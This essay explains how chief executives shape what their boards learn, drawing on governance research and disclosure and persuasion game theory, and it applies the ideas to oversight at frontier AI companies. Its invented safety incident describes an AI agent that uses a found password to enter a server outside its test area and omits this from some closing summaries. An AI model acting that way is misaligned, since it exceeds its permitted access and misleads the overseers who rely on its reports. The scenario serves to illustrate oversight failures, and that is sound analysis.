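# How chief executives control the information their boards see, and what this means for AI companies

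## What does a board see, and who decides what it sees?

A board of directors is the small group of people who hold final authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. To use this power well, directors need to know how the company is doing and how the chief executive behaves. Most of what they know comes from the chief executive or that executive's subordinates.

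Researchers have studied this dependence since at least the 1970s. It drew wider attention in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive for a lack of candour. The stakes are unusually high at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, because a chief executive who meant to misuse such a system would also be the board's main source of knowledge about it.

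### What a board does

*Evolving board oversight*, a survey by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, states that "management's job is to manage, whereas the board's role is to oversee." The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that writes governance standards, lists the board's tasks in its *Principles of Corporate Governance*. Directors guide strategy, oversee major spending and risk, and select, monitor and if necessary replace the top executives. Management does the rest, including hiring engineers, building the product and signing contracts.

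Directors do not always put oversight first. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) reviews an older survey in which 75% of directors said that they set strategy and overall direction, 45% mentioned overseeing top management, and 26% mentioned hiring and firing it. Very few of those directors were American, so the figures may not apply to US companies. Some fieldwork from the same period found boards too passive to discipline anyone. This fits the theory of managerial hegemony, which holds that managers have the real power even though boards have the legal authority. Later studies found that chief executives had become more likely to lose their jobs, which suggests that boards have become tougher.

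Boards have inside directors, who are also executives of the company, and independent directors, who have no job there and no significant business tie to it. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under its rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them within the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period on top of director's fees. Large dealings between the company and the director's own employer also disqualify a director. The tests cover jobs, money and family, but not what the director knows about the company.

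Inside directors have become rarer. *The Multiple Roles of Corporate Boards of Directors* (Dallas, 2003) reports that the average board of a US public company had five inside directors in 1973 and two in 1998. Spencer Stuart (2025), a recruitment firm that surveys the large US companies in the S&P 500 every year, counted 10.7 directors on the average board, 86% of them independent. On 65% of boards, only one director was not independent, usually the chief executive. The change made boards more independent of management, but it also removed the finance or operations heads who might have contradicted the chief executive from first-hand knowledge.

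### Meetings and papers

The S&P 500 boards that Spencer Stuart counted met 7.1 times a year on average, and nearly a third met five times or fewer. Independent directors sit on an average of two public company boards, and many have other work. Many hear little between meetings. In a survey of directors' priorities for 2026 by Corporate Board Member, a magazine for directors, 53% said they do not often get real-time data.

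Directors rely heavily on the board pack, the reports and papers that management sends them before a meeting. According to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), an employee writes each paper, a senior executive sponsors it and answers for its content, and the company secretary, the official who organises the board's work, collects the papers and sends them out. The secretary does not necessarily check them. Pantelides reports that one participant in a discussion said the secretary's team leaves checking to the sponsors, who generally lack the time.

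The average pack now runs to 220 pages, which would take seven to twenty hours to read. Directors spend about four, though Pantelides calls that figure anecdotal. In the underlying survey, 54% of respondents said key messages get buried in their pack, and only 48% said directors always get the papers five working days before a meeting. Board Intelligence, which co-produced this guidance, sells board-reporting tools, so it has an interest in making packs look bad. It also co-produced the US survey behind Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026), in which half of organisations said directors had recently told them the papers were too long.

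Someone therefore has to choose what the board sees. The Society for Corporate Governance's *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (2026) attributes good meetings to "careful curation of information" that begins months beforehand. More than half of the organisations in the US survey set the agenda at least four weeks ahead. At 72% of companies in the Society for Corporate Governance's *2025 Governance Function*, the chief governance officer or a direct subordinate reviews every committee paper before directors receive it. Most of this is good practice, and directors ask for it. But because leaving things out is a normal part of preparing board papers, directors cannot infer anyone's motive from a gap in them.

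Directors also meet without the chief executive, and usually without any other manager, in what are called executive sessions. NACD's *Executive Sessions* (2024), a guide from the US directors' association, explains that "executive" here refers to decision-making, not to executives. The New York Stock Exchange requires at least one such session a year, and Nasdaq at least two. Directors can speak more freely in these sessions, for instance about the chief executive's pay or performance, but they still rely mostly on information that came from management.

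### An invented safety incident

A fictional AI company is five weeks from releasing a new model. An engineer is testing the model as an agent that carries out long computer tasks on its own. In 14 of 400 runs, the model comes across a password in a stray file and uses it to enter a server outside the test area. In three of those runs, its closing summary doesn't mention doing so. The engineer writes a two-page note, attaches the logs, points out that most of the 14 runs involved long tasks, and recommends holding the release until someone understands the cause.

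The information could have been lost at this point. An engineer short of time might blame the test set-up and write nothing, wait for a rerun before telling anyone, or describe the finding as "odd password use", which would alarm nobody.

The team lead gets a dozen such notes that week and turns each into one row of a tracking sheet. The row for this note reads: "Model used out-of-scope password in 3.5% of agent runs. Severity: medium. Action: clean up test files." The lead left out the three misleading summaries because each note gets only one row and the password use looked like the bigger problem. The new wording also shifts the fault from the model to the files. A cautious lead might hold the row back for another week, until a second batch of runs confirmed the finding.

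Two weeks later the row reaches the vice-president in charge of the release. By then the team has deleted the stray file and repeated the test, and the model has stayed inside the test area in all 400 runs. In the monthly report to the chief, the vice-president lists "one medium-severity issue, resolved". It is resolved in the sense that the model now passes the test, but nobody has checked whether the model would use another password if it found one. The engineer's advice to hold the release is missing, and the vice-president, who has a launch date to meet, has little reason to look for it. If the report is a month late, the chief will read it after the launch.

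The chief executive has two pages in the board pack for the new model and gives safety one line: "Pre-release testing is complete and the team has resolved all issues." The chief executive could also have cut the line or put off the subject until the next meeting, when customers would already be using the model. Directors who read the line don't learn about the server, the misleading summary or the engineer who wanted to wait. But nobody who passed the information up told an outright lie, and the chief executive may never have heard of the engineer's note.

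### What the chief can control

In the example information gets lost without anyone steering it. A chief who does want to steer has three means of doing so.

One way a chief executive controls what the board sees is by choosing which staff the directors meet. For example, a vice-president may present a launch to the board while the engineer who ran the test is absent. The OECD acknowledges that directors from outside management usually have less access to information than managers do, and it suggests putting them in touch with people such as the company secretary, the head of risk and the internal auditor. Those contacts would help, but the directors would still not hear from the engineer.

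The chief also influences what the reports contain. A pack might include a standing page of unresolved safety findings, or a note of any staff who advised against a release, but the chief can have both left out. The chief can also make information harder to find by adding material. Pantelides quotes a finance chief on "saturation bombing", the habit of writing down everything about a subject in the hope that some of it is relevant. If the 14 runs appear on page 190 of 220, the company has disclosed them, but few directors will read that far.

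The chief executive also chooses how to frame results. They can tell the board that the model behaved as intended in 96.5% of runs, or that it entered a forbidden server 14 times in one round of testing. Both statements are true, but the board would discuss them very differently.

Chief executives don't fully control what their boards see. Directors can ask for papers, and a strong chair can back a company secretary who sends poor papers back to their authors. Pantelides names the chair and the chief executive as the two people best able to enforce reporting standards, but one person holds both posts at 39% of S&P 500 companies, according to Spencer Stuart.

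### Three kinds of chief

Three kinds of chief executive might write the line about resolved issues. An honest one writes it because board papers have to be short and the problem seems to be solved. If a director asks what the issues were, this chief finds out and reports back, so good questions and better papers repair most of the damage.

A chief executive who hides poor results writes the same line because a delay would expose a missed target. The results tend to come out, though the board may find out late. Customers leave, cash runs short, and banks, auditors and customers keep their own records of this.

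The dangerous chief intends to misuse the company's technology or power and hides this from the board. This chief might write the line because they want a model that enters other people's servers and leaves the intrusion out of its summary.

This last person is the hardest to detect, partly because the usual outside checks cover other things. Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can detect managers' wrongdoing directly. They argue that, at best, it relies on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the news media. Auditors examine accounts, while regulators and reporters mostly work from filings, complaints and harm that has already happened. A plan to misuse an AI system might not appear in any of these before the chief executive acts on it.

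Performance is also a poor guide to whether a chief executive is dangerous. Adams and colleagues distinguish between monitoring what managers do and assessing how able they are, and note that theorists have concentrated on ability. But a dangerous chief executive may be extremely able. When sales are growing and investors are keen, every figure in the board's papers can be correct and give directors a reason to keep the chief executive, whereas bad results would at least prompt them to ask questions.

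A chief executive's hidden intention is harder still for a board to detect. A dangerous chief can do everything an honest one does until the moment of misuse, including answering awkward questions in full, and lose very little by it. A long record of candour about budgets and product delays is therefore weak evidence about this danger. Some reassurance comes from the fact that large-scale misuse would probably take more than one person, since it needs computing power, access rights and staff to set things up. Some of those staff may notice, but their knowledge protects the company only if it can reach a director without passing through the chief.

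### Why AI companies are a demanding test

Boards have an even harder time staying informed at an AI company. The subject is technical, and few directors could judge whether deleting a stray file had fixed the model or only the test. Even among companies in general, Spencer Stuart found that 63% of directors but only 43% of chief executives thought the board had the expertise needed for the company's most pressing issues. AI companies also routinely keep secrets because rivals and foreign governments want their models, and this gives a chief executive a respectable reason to tell directors less. A team can finish testing a model and release it between two board meetings. One group trains the model, another tests it, and a third runs the computers, and the chief executive may be the only person who hears from all of them.

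## Why do directors depend on the chief executive for information?

Researchers noticed that chief executives dominate their boards well before anyone attributed this to information. They first explained it by votes and appointments. Information became a central explanation later, as reforms dealt with some of the other causes.

### Managerial hegemony

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that ownership of the largest American companies had spread so widely that often no shareholder had enough votes to choose the board. They judged that management controlled 44% of the 200 largest companies outside banking. Management held this control through proxy forms, which let someone else cast a shareholder's vote. Managers sent out the forms and named the people who would cast the votes, so in effect they chose the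 directors who supervised them.

For *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971), the Harvard professor Myles Mace asked executives and directors what boards did. He found that most boards did not set strategy, ask searching questions or choose the president, then the usual title for the chief executive. Directors gave advice, and managers prepared more carefully because they knew they would face the board. Directors took charge only in a crisis, such as when the president died suddenly or results became too bad to ignore. Mace attributed much of this to the president's power to pick directors. Many directors also ran companies themselves and did not want awkward questions from their own boards.

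In *Corporate Control, Corporate Power* (1981), the economist Edward Herman put more weight on managers' knowledge. He argued that managers have power because of what he called their strategic position, meaning that they are at the company every day, know its business and draft the proposals. Herman also distinguished control from constraint. Outside directors and lenders seldom decide what a company does, but they can rule out some actions, and they gain influence when the company gets into trouble.

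Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver surveyed and interviewed a large sample of directors for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989) and concluded that boards behaved more like the chief executive's pawns than the potentates the law intended. Lorsch revisited the reasons in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms* (2013). Boards met about six times a year for about a day, and many experienced directors said they had needed a year or more to understand the business. Their main source of information was the executives who reported to the chief executive. Lorsch does not accuse those executives of hiding things, but he thinks their control of information still shifted the balance of power. In almost all companies the chief executive also chaired the board, and so controlled the agenda and could encourage or discourage directors from speaking. Directors thought it improper to criticise the chief executive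 in a meeting or to talk among themselves without the chief executive present.

Directors' legal power to dismiss the chief executive was of limited help, because they could not threaten to fire someone or cut their pay at every disagreement. Lorsch considered solidarity a more practical source of power, since few chief executives would hold out for long against a united board. But directors will find it hard to unite if they feel they are not allowed to talk in private.

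The Business Roundtable, a lobby group of chief executives, replied that the research must be flawed because chief executives accepted their boards' authority. Many directors evidently disagreed. During the 1990s, many boards appointed a majority of independent directors, began meeting privately without the chief executive, chose someone else as their leader, and gave independent directors control over choosing new members. Most did so before any rule required it. Lorsch explains that directors saw these changes as solutions to problems they had described in the interviews.

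The reforms addressed the causes that Berle, Means and Mace had stressed: who appoints directors, who runs the meeting and what behavior is considered polite. But the reforms gave directors no new way to learn what was happening inside the company, apart from the audit committee's dealings with the auditors.

### Mitchell's structural hole

One of the reforms may even have made the information problem worse. *Structural Holes, CEOs, and Informational Monopolies* (Mitchell, 2005) takes its argument from Ronald Burt, a sociologist who studied structural holes, the gaps between groups that have no members or contacts in common. Anyone who bridges such a gap gains power over both groups.

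Mitchell gives the example of a university where the physicists and the law professors never meet. Some women in each department want childcare on campus, but neither group is large enough to get it alone. They could press for it together if a law professor got to know a physicist. Otherwise, the university's president is the only link between the departments and decides what each learns about the other. The president can tell the law school that childcare for the physicists will come out of the law school's budget, then cite the law school's protest to the physicists as a reason to refuse. A single friendship between the departments would be enough to expose the trick.

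Boards used to have more than one link to a company's staff. When several executives sat on the board, each knew people in their own part of the company. The bankers and lawyers who worked with the company's managers, and who often held board seats too, also knew people there. A director who doubted the chief executive's account could, for instance, ask the head of finance. Reformers then replaced most of these executives, bankers and lawyers with independent directors, who by definition have no such ties. This often left the chief executive as the only link between the board and the staff.

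From this Mitchell drew two hypotheses:

1. A company with an inside board will have a weak chief executive, whom the board dominates.
2. A company with an independent board will have a strong chief executive, who dominates the board.

Mitchell defines an inside board as one with a significant number of executives besides the chief, though not necessarily a majority. The usual view is the opposite of his, because executives owe their jobs to the chief and seem unlikely to oppose their boss. Mitchell answers that challenges to a chief develop in private, outside the meeting. An executive can give the facts to an independent director to raise, which protects the executive from reprisal. He admits that he has no evidence for this step. It also depends on an executive being willing to talk, even though the chief might well guess the source.

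The chief executive does not see everything either. Mitchell notes that managers one or two levels down can filter what reaches the chief, or can join with the chief to withhold information from the board. A chief can also choose not to learn something. Mitchell suggests that Jeffrey Skilling of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, may have arranged not to hear what his finance chief was doing so that he could later deny knowing. Skilling is a doubtful example, because a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy the year after the article appeared, but the tactic is plausible. Directors would have trouble telling whether a chief lacked information or was withholding it.

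How much directors depend on the chief executive also varies with the company's structure. In a steep hierarchy, only a few executives report to the chief, and they may have better contacts lower down than the chief has. In a flat company, the chief hears from many units that have less to do with one another. Mitchell therefore tentatively expects chiefs to be strongest in flat companies with independent boards. Large American companies became flatter between 1986 and 1999, as the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief rose from 4.4 to 7.2. An AI company with separate technical groups under one chief would come close to Mitchell's description.

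Mitchell lists several exceptions. A forceful chief executive can subdue a board full of executives, and stubborn independent directors can insist on checking what they hear. Boards tend to demand outside advice, for example from investment bankers, when they face a takeover bid. Auditors supply some financial information, though they work closely with management to produce it. A chief financial officer may know one of the independent directors from another company's board. Mitchell also concedes that a wholly independent board is an ideal type that may not exist in practice, and that he had not tested his hypotheses. He could cite two findings in support of them, but both have other possible explanations. Bhagat and Black found that more independent boards did not improve company performance, and Westphal found that chief executives who faced such boards did more to flatter and persuade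 them.

The argument is most convincing about directors' access to information, because executives who leave a board take their first-hand knowledge with them. It is less certain that the chief executive then dominates the board, because directors who know little can still be suspicious and can still vote.

### Access, accuracy and assimilation

A board with more contacts inside the company might still be badly informed. *Informational Autonomy in the Boardroom* (Sharpe, 2013) divides the difficulty into three problems, and a board that has solved any two can still face the third.

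Access is the problem closest to Mitchell's. The chief executive can get information from any source in the company at any time, while the board relies mainly on one channel, which the chief executive controls. For example, many managers do not show directors the performance measures they use to judge the company or a new strategy. The board may then be assessing the chief executive on figures that the chief executive does not rely on. Sharpe cites a survey in which independent directors were less satisfied than other directors with the financial, operational and strategic information they received, as one would expect if ties inside the company help directors get information.

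The information a chief executive gives the board may be inaccurate even when the chief means to be fair. People tend to overvalue evidence for a decision they have made and undervalue evidence against it. A chief who has committed the company to a new product may therefore fill the board pack with favourable material and believe that it is balanced. Sharpe distinguishes this from deliberate distortion, such as hiding a loss, but the board receives a slanted picture in both cases. Directors often make the problem worse by trusting a report because it comes from someone in authority.

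Even complete and accurate information is useless if directors fail to take it in. This is the problem of assimilation. In 2001 the board of Tyco, an American conglomerate, knew that the company lent money to its executives. The directors did not look into the terms or check whether the chief executive, Dennis Kozlowski, had repaid his loans. The loans later became part of a public scandal. A new channel of information would not have helped, because the directors already knew about the loans and should have asked about them.

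Shapira (2026) argues in *Board Overload* that overload also distorts the agenda, so that boards spend too little time on long-term strategy and systemic risk. He wants regulators to consider shortening the list of matters that boards must handle themselves. If he is right, a company could send its directors more information about safety every year while they pay less attention to the most serious risks.

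Sharpe thinks that appointing a separate chair, which many reformers hoped would make boards better informed, solves none of the three problems. An outside chair still waits for the chief executive to send information, so access is no better. The same managers prepare that information with the same biases, so it is no more accurate. The board also gains little capacity to absorb it, because the chair works part-time like the other directors, who spent an average of sixteen hours a month on board work in the survey she cites. Her cautionary example is Howard Schultz, who knew Starbucks better than most outside chairs will ever know their companies. He stepped down as chief executive in 2000 but stayed on as chairman, and later admitted that he had failed to notice the company's strategic mistakes. Its share price fell from about $32 to $18 in the last two years that he was chairman but not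 chief executive.

Still, a separate chair can take control of the agenda away from the chief executive, a benefit that Sharpe passes over. Lorsch counted that control among the chief executive's main advantages. A chair with no stake in a product launch can put unresolved safety findings on the agenda and ask for the test logs, which helps once the board suspects a problem. Sharpe would prefer to give directors access to the company's databases and staff, or to give the board its own ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

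### Informational capture and a staff for the board

*Captured Boards* (Nili and Kastiel, 2017) calls the result informational capture, in which a board is formally independent but relies on management for what it knows. A summary on LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, lists four causes. Directors lack direct access to company information. They receive a great deal of material but lack the means to analyse it in time. Most have general business skills but know little about the particular company or industry, which can take years to learn. Finally, people who know little are more prone to groupthink, which makes them rely on management even more.

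The last cause makes the other three self-reinforcing. Directors who do not understand the business are less likely to notice gaps in the board pack, and a board that never notices gaps has no reason to look for information elsewhere.

Nili and Kastiel found a partial exception in what they call super directors. Investors who buy shares to press for changes sometimes win a board seat for their own nominee, and their analysts then work through the company's figures for that director. This gives the rest of the board a second view of the business. But most companies never attract such an investor, and the nominees usually leave after a few years, taking their knowledge with them. Conflicts of interest may also stop nominees from seeing some information or sharing it with their analysts, and the investors behind them may care only about the short term.

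One proposed remedy for this dependence is a board suite, a permanent full-time staff that works for the directors. According to LexBlog, the suite would request information from management, summarise it and judge whether it was complete. It would also keep the board's knowledge in one place when directors change. The drawbacks are the extra cost and the difficulty of setting it up.

In Sharpe's terms, a board suite would help most with assimilation, because its staff would have time to read all 220 pages. It would help with accuracy if they knew enough to recognise a slanted summary. It would help least with access as long as it had to ask management for its material. In the invented safety incident, a good analyst might have wondered what "resolved" meant and asked for the test results, but would have learned about the misleading summaries only by getting the engineer's note or meeting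 the engineer.

### The case for relying on the chief

Some economists see the division between managers and boards as a strength. Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen made the best-known case in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983). In their account, a decision has four steps. Managers should propose it and carry it out, and the board should approve it and check the results. This protects shareholders because the people who propose a project do not also approve it and judge how it went. Outside directors have a reason to do the job properly because they want a reputation as good judges of other people's decisions.

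Fama and Jensen, however, expected senior managers to be the board's most influential members, because those managers had detailed knowledge of the company and could report on one another as well as on themselves. Their defence of boards thus relied on the same links between board and company that Mitchell says later reforms removed. *Powerful Independent Directors* (2026) recalls the sensible reasoning behind those reforms, which was that employees, contractors and close relatives of a chief executive would be reluctant to restrain that executive. But its own analysis finds no relation between independent directors and company performance.

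Relying on the chief executive can also be efficient. A chief works on the company full time and should know more about it than anyone else, and a board that tried to match that knowledge would spend a lot of money duplicating it. Sharpe reports another argument from people who defend having one person as both chair and chief executive. They argue that when outsiders police managers more closely, managers may try to outwit them, whereas a board that acts as a partner may hear more. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a formal model that likewise links friendlier boards to better-informed chiefs.

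These arguments are strong for most of a board's work. A director who wants to know whether a data centre will open on time may as well ask the person in charge of building it. But the arguments are weak when the question is whether the chief executive can be trusted, because the saving then comes from letting the chief executive supply the evidence about their own trustworthiness. An efficient board would pay for other sources on that question and rely on the chief executive for nearly everything else.

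Stevelman and Haan (2020) argue in *Boards in Information Governance* that this picture of passive boards is out of date. They say many boards now help decide what the company measures and reports, and use what they learn to advise on strategy and set the chief executive's pay. Their clearest example is the audit committee, which has become more involved in financial reporting, risk and legal compliance. The article partly describes what boards do and partly recommends what they should do, so it does not show how common the practice is. It does show that directors can become less dependent on the chief executive where the law gives them firm duties and the company keeps records that someone can check.

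### Boards that dismiss their chiefs

The most obvious difficulty for managerial hegemony, the view that managers hold the real power, is that boards do fire managers, and more often than they once did. Its defenders can reply that Mace allowed for this, since he found that boards acted in a crisis. By then, directors may have learned from falling sales or an angry bank what the chief executive had not told them.

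Some later evidence fits this weaker version of the theory. The CFA Institute (2015) summarises research on co-opted directors, meaning those who joined the board after the chief executive took office. Boards with more of these directors were less likely to fire a chief executive who performed badly, generally even when the co-opted directors counted as independent. This supports Mace's point about appointments better than Mitchell's about information, because directors may go easy on the person who brought them in even when they know how badly the company is doing.

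If every dismissal counts as a crisis, no dismissal can count against the weaker version of the theory. A fairer test is whether boards ever remove a chief executive while the business is doing well. OpenAI's board did this when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so the strict form of the theory is false. But Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Mace and Herman described this kind of gap between a board's legal authority and its real power.

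A chief executive who controls what directors learn can leave them without a reason to use their power of dismissal, especially while results are good. The directors still hold that power, so controlling information has a narrower effect than hegemony theory suggests.

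## When is it in a chief executive's interest to inform the board?

A chief executive who can hide bad news doesn't always gain by hiding it. Directors may draw their own conclusions from silence, and they give better advice about problems they know of. Economists study these effects with games, which are simplified situations where players have known aims and act in a fixed order. Several games are about salesmen or prosecutors, but they apply to a chief executive and a board with little change.

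### Why silence can look bad

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) made the classic case that people with something to sell will end up telling the truth. In Milgrom's game, a salesman knows several facts about a product. He may report, conceal or vaguely describe each one, but may not misreport it. The buyer then decides how much to buy, knowing that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

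Suppose a chief executive has a safety grade for a new AI model, from 1 (worst) to 5, with every grade equally likely, and wants the board to think well of the model. If chiefs never showed their grades, directors would assume the average, 3, so a chief with a 4 or a 5 would show it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a chief with a 3 would show it too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a chief with a 2 would also show it. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only a chief with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing the grade, so directors can infer that a silent chief has a 1.

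Milgrom's proof also covers vague reports. The salesman can always tell the whole truth, and would do so if the buyer's estimate were below the true value, so the estimate never settles too low. A buyer who reasons correctly is also right on average, and an estimate that is never too low can be right on average only if it is never too high.

The argument holds only if the board can check what the chief executive reports and can tell when the chief executive is holding something back. Milgrom admits that the second condition is extreme, since the board would have to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

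Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts, which lets the salesman report just the best ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown, but never learns how much worse it is. If a chief executive has 40 test results and the board has time for five, the chief executive would show the five best. Sharpe's problem of assimilation therefore hinders unravelling even when directors could check every result.

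### When the chief may not know

Unravelling stops early if the chief might have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One answer is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, make the same assumption in one version of their model and find that the manager discloses only news that is good enough.

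Suppose that 300 of 400 chief executives have a safety score for their model, and the other 100 have none because the tests are unfinished. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The roughly 100 chiefs with scores below 33 stay silent, so about half of all the silent chiefs are withholding a score. The withheld scores average about 17, and the models without scores would average 50 if tested. A board that hears nothing cannot tell which group its chief is in, so it expects a score of about 33. Given that expectation, no chief with a score would gain by changing whether they disclose it.

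If 99% of chiefs had a score, only those with scores below about 9 would stay silent. So the board benefits from knowing which reports have reached the chief, even before it knows what is in them. A dated list of the safety reports sent to the chief's office would make it much harder for the chief to claim not to have seen any results.

It also gives a chief a reason to avoid such lists. In the invented safety incident, the chief may never have heard of the engineer's note, and a board that later found it could not have been sure whether the chief had known. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, illustrate the same difficulty with Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives they still call murky about ten years later. They argue that a listener who is unsure of the facts, and unsure whether the speaker knows them, cannot rely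 on unravelling.

A second source of information may lead the chief executive to volunteer more to the board, or less. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) study several senders who report to one decision-maker. If hiding facts itself hurts the sender, then under some conditions each sender reveals more when the others do. If disclosing facts itself hurts the sender, each tends to leave disclosure to the others, and an extra sender can leave the decision-maker worse off. A company whose lawyers worry about every written safety finding may be closer to the second case.

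### Better advice or closer monitoring

So far the chief has shared information only because silence looked worse. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, add a more positive reason, which is that an informed board gives better advice. Their model rests on four ideas:

- The chief values control and dislikes monitoring.
- The chief likes advice, because it raises the company's value without overriding the chief's choices.
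- Information makes the board better at both monitoring and advising.
- The board depends on the chief for facts about the company.

The shareholders first choose how independent the board is. The company then faces an unusual choice between projects, such as whether to enter a new business. The chief executive learns something about which project would suit the company and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the board gathers its own information and decides how hard to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers; otherwise, the chief executive chooses and the board can only advise. More independent boards monitor harder because their members' careers depend less on the chief executive.

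Some notation, simpler than the paper's, brings out the choice. Let π₁ be the chance that the board takes over the decision if the chief shares the information, and π₀ the chance if the chief doesn't. Let v₁ and v₀ be the value to the chief of the board's advice in each case, and let L be what the chief loses when the board takes over. The chief shares if

(1 − π₁)v₁ − (1 − π₀)v₀ > (π₁ − π₀)L

The left side is the improvement in advice the chief can expect, counting only the cases where the chief keeps control and can use the advice. The right side is the added risk of losing control, multiplied by how bad losing it would be for the chief.

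Suppose that, to a chief executive, informed advice is worth 10, uninformed advice is worth 4, and losing control is a loss of 20. Advice has value only if the chief executive stays in control. With a friendly board, sharing information raises the chance of a takeover from 5% to 10%. The expected value of advice rises by 5.2 (90% of 10 minus 95% of 4) and the expected loss from a takeover rises by 1, so the chief executive shares. With a tough board, sharing raises the chance from 20% to 50%. The expected value of advice then rises by only 1.8, while the expected loss rises by 6, so the chief executive withholds the information because the board is too likely to use it to take control.

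Adams and Ferreira say that directors spend too little time at the company to know what they should be asking for, so the board can't simply punish a chief who says nothing. They suggest modelling this by including a chance that the chief has no information either, which is close to Dye's assumption.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may be better off electing a somewhat friendly board. They also consider dividing the board's two jobs, advising and monitoring, between separate boards, as some European countries do with management and supervisory boards. The chief executive can then talk freely to the advisers without informing the monitors. In a single board, an audit committee can do part of the supervisory board's work. Rules that make directors more independent may hurt shareholders when one board does both jobs, but not when two boards divide them.

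The result applies to business choices on which the chief executive and the board mildly disagree, and has little bearing on misconduct. It also assumes that the chief executive values the board's advice. One who has received poor advice for years would have less reason to share information, even with directors who are friends.

### Talk that costs nothing

In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive can withhold information. In *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010), the chief executive can also exaggerate. The messages in that model are cheap talk, which means the board cannot verify them and sending them carries no penalty in itself.

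In this model, the company must decide how much to invest, and the best amount depends on two numbers. The chief executive knows the first, and the board may discover either of them by its own efforts. The board wants to invest the best amount. The chief executive likes running a bigger company, so he or she wants to invest a fixed sum more, called the bias.

This example ignores the second number and assumes that the best investment is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100 million, and that the chief always wants $10 million more. If the board believed exact figures, the chief would add $10 million to each one. The board would learn to subtract it, the chief would add more, and exact figures would soon tell the board nothing. But the chief can still credibly report whether the best amount is above or below $30 million. The board then invests $15 million if the答 is "below" and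 $65 million if it is "above". When the best amount is exactly $30 million, the chief wants $40 million, which is equally far from both investments. When it is lower, the chief prefers the $15 million investment, and when it is higher, the $65 million one, so the chief has no reason to lie.

The chief executive's messages get vaguer as the bias grows. Once the bias exceeds a quarter of the range ($25 million here), they carry no information.

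The board can compensate by choosing its members well. Some directors are monitors, who try to find out what the chief knows, and others are advisers, who look for things the chief doesn't know. Because the number of seats is fixed, adding monitors leaves fewer advisers, so the board comes up with fewer ideas of its own. Adding monitors doesn't make the chief's messages vaguer, because their precision depends only on the bias and on how much the chief knows that the board doesn't. In Adams and Ferreira's model, by contrast, vigilance itself makes the chief withhold information.

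The model also implies that the board should decide for itself only when the chief executive's bias is large. When the bias is small, a little overspending does less harm than acting on vague reports, so the board should leave the decision to the chief executive. A larger bias generally calls for more monitors, but the best number drops at the point where the board takes the decision back, because a board that decides for itself can make full use of what its advisers discover.

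As a result, a moderately biased chief who can influence the choice of directors may want more monitors than the shareholders do, because a board with few advisers learns less on its own and is more willing to let the chief decide. The published version, *Board composition and CEO power* (2014), keeps this finding. A chief's support for monitors is therefore poor evidence of good faith. Baldenius and colleagues add that when the chief picks the board, a law that strengthens monitoring, such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, helps shareholders only if the chief's bias is small.

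A chief executive can also keep control of a decision by choosing complicated projects. The greater the chief executive's information advantage over directors, the more the board loses by deciding for itself from vague reports. Shareholders can sometimes prevent this by appointing more advisers beforehand, which commits the board to making the decision itself.

### Designing the test in advance

A chief executive who neither lies nor hides anything can still influence the board by choosing which test to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows the extent of this influence with the example of a prosecutor who chooses an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. A chief executive seeking approval for a project is in the prosecutor's position.

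Suppose a project has a 0.3 chance of being safe, and the board will approve it if it thinks the chance is at least 0.5. At first, neither the chief executive nor the board knows whether the project is safe. The chief executive wants it approved either way and chooses how to test it. The board sees which test the chief executive chose and the result, and then decides.

Without any test, the board rejects the project, because its 0.3 probability of being safe is below the 0.5 that the board requires. A perfect test would win approval 30% of the time. The chief executive can do better with a test that passes every safe project and also passes 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 projects, all 300 safe ones pass, and so do 300 of the 700 unsafe ones. A project that passes is therefore safe with probability 300/600, which is exactly 0.5, so the board approves 600 projects, or 60%.

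| Test | Projects approved | Unsafe projects approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The chief's choice | 600 | 300 | 700 |

The board makes no more correct decisions with the chief's test than with no test. It approves twice as many projects as are safe, even though it knows how the test works and reasons correctly. The chief chose 3/7 because a stricter test would pass fewer projects, and passing a looser one would be evidence too weak to persuade the board.

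Such a test need not look suspicious. In the hypothetical safety incident, the model misused the password mostly on long tasks. A test plan of mainly short tasks would therefore miss many unsafe models, and a chief executive who approved it could then show the board every result.

A newcomer would also struggle to spot the problem from the record. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, asks what an inexperienced prosecutor could infer from a court's conviction rate alone. If earlier prosecutors had designed their cases this way, only half of those convicted would be guilty. Likewise, a new director who learns that the board approved 60% of projects cannot tell whether 60% were safe or only 30%.

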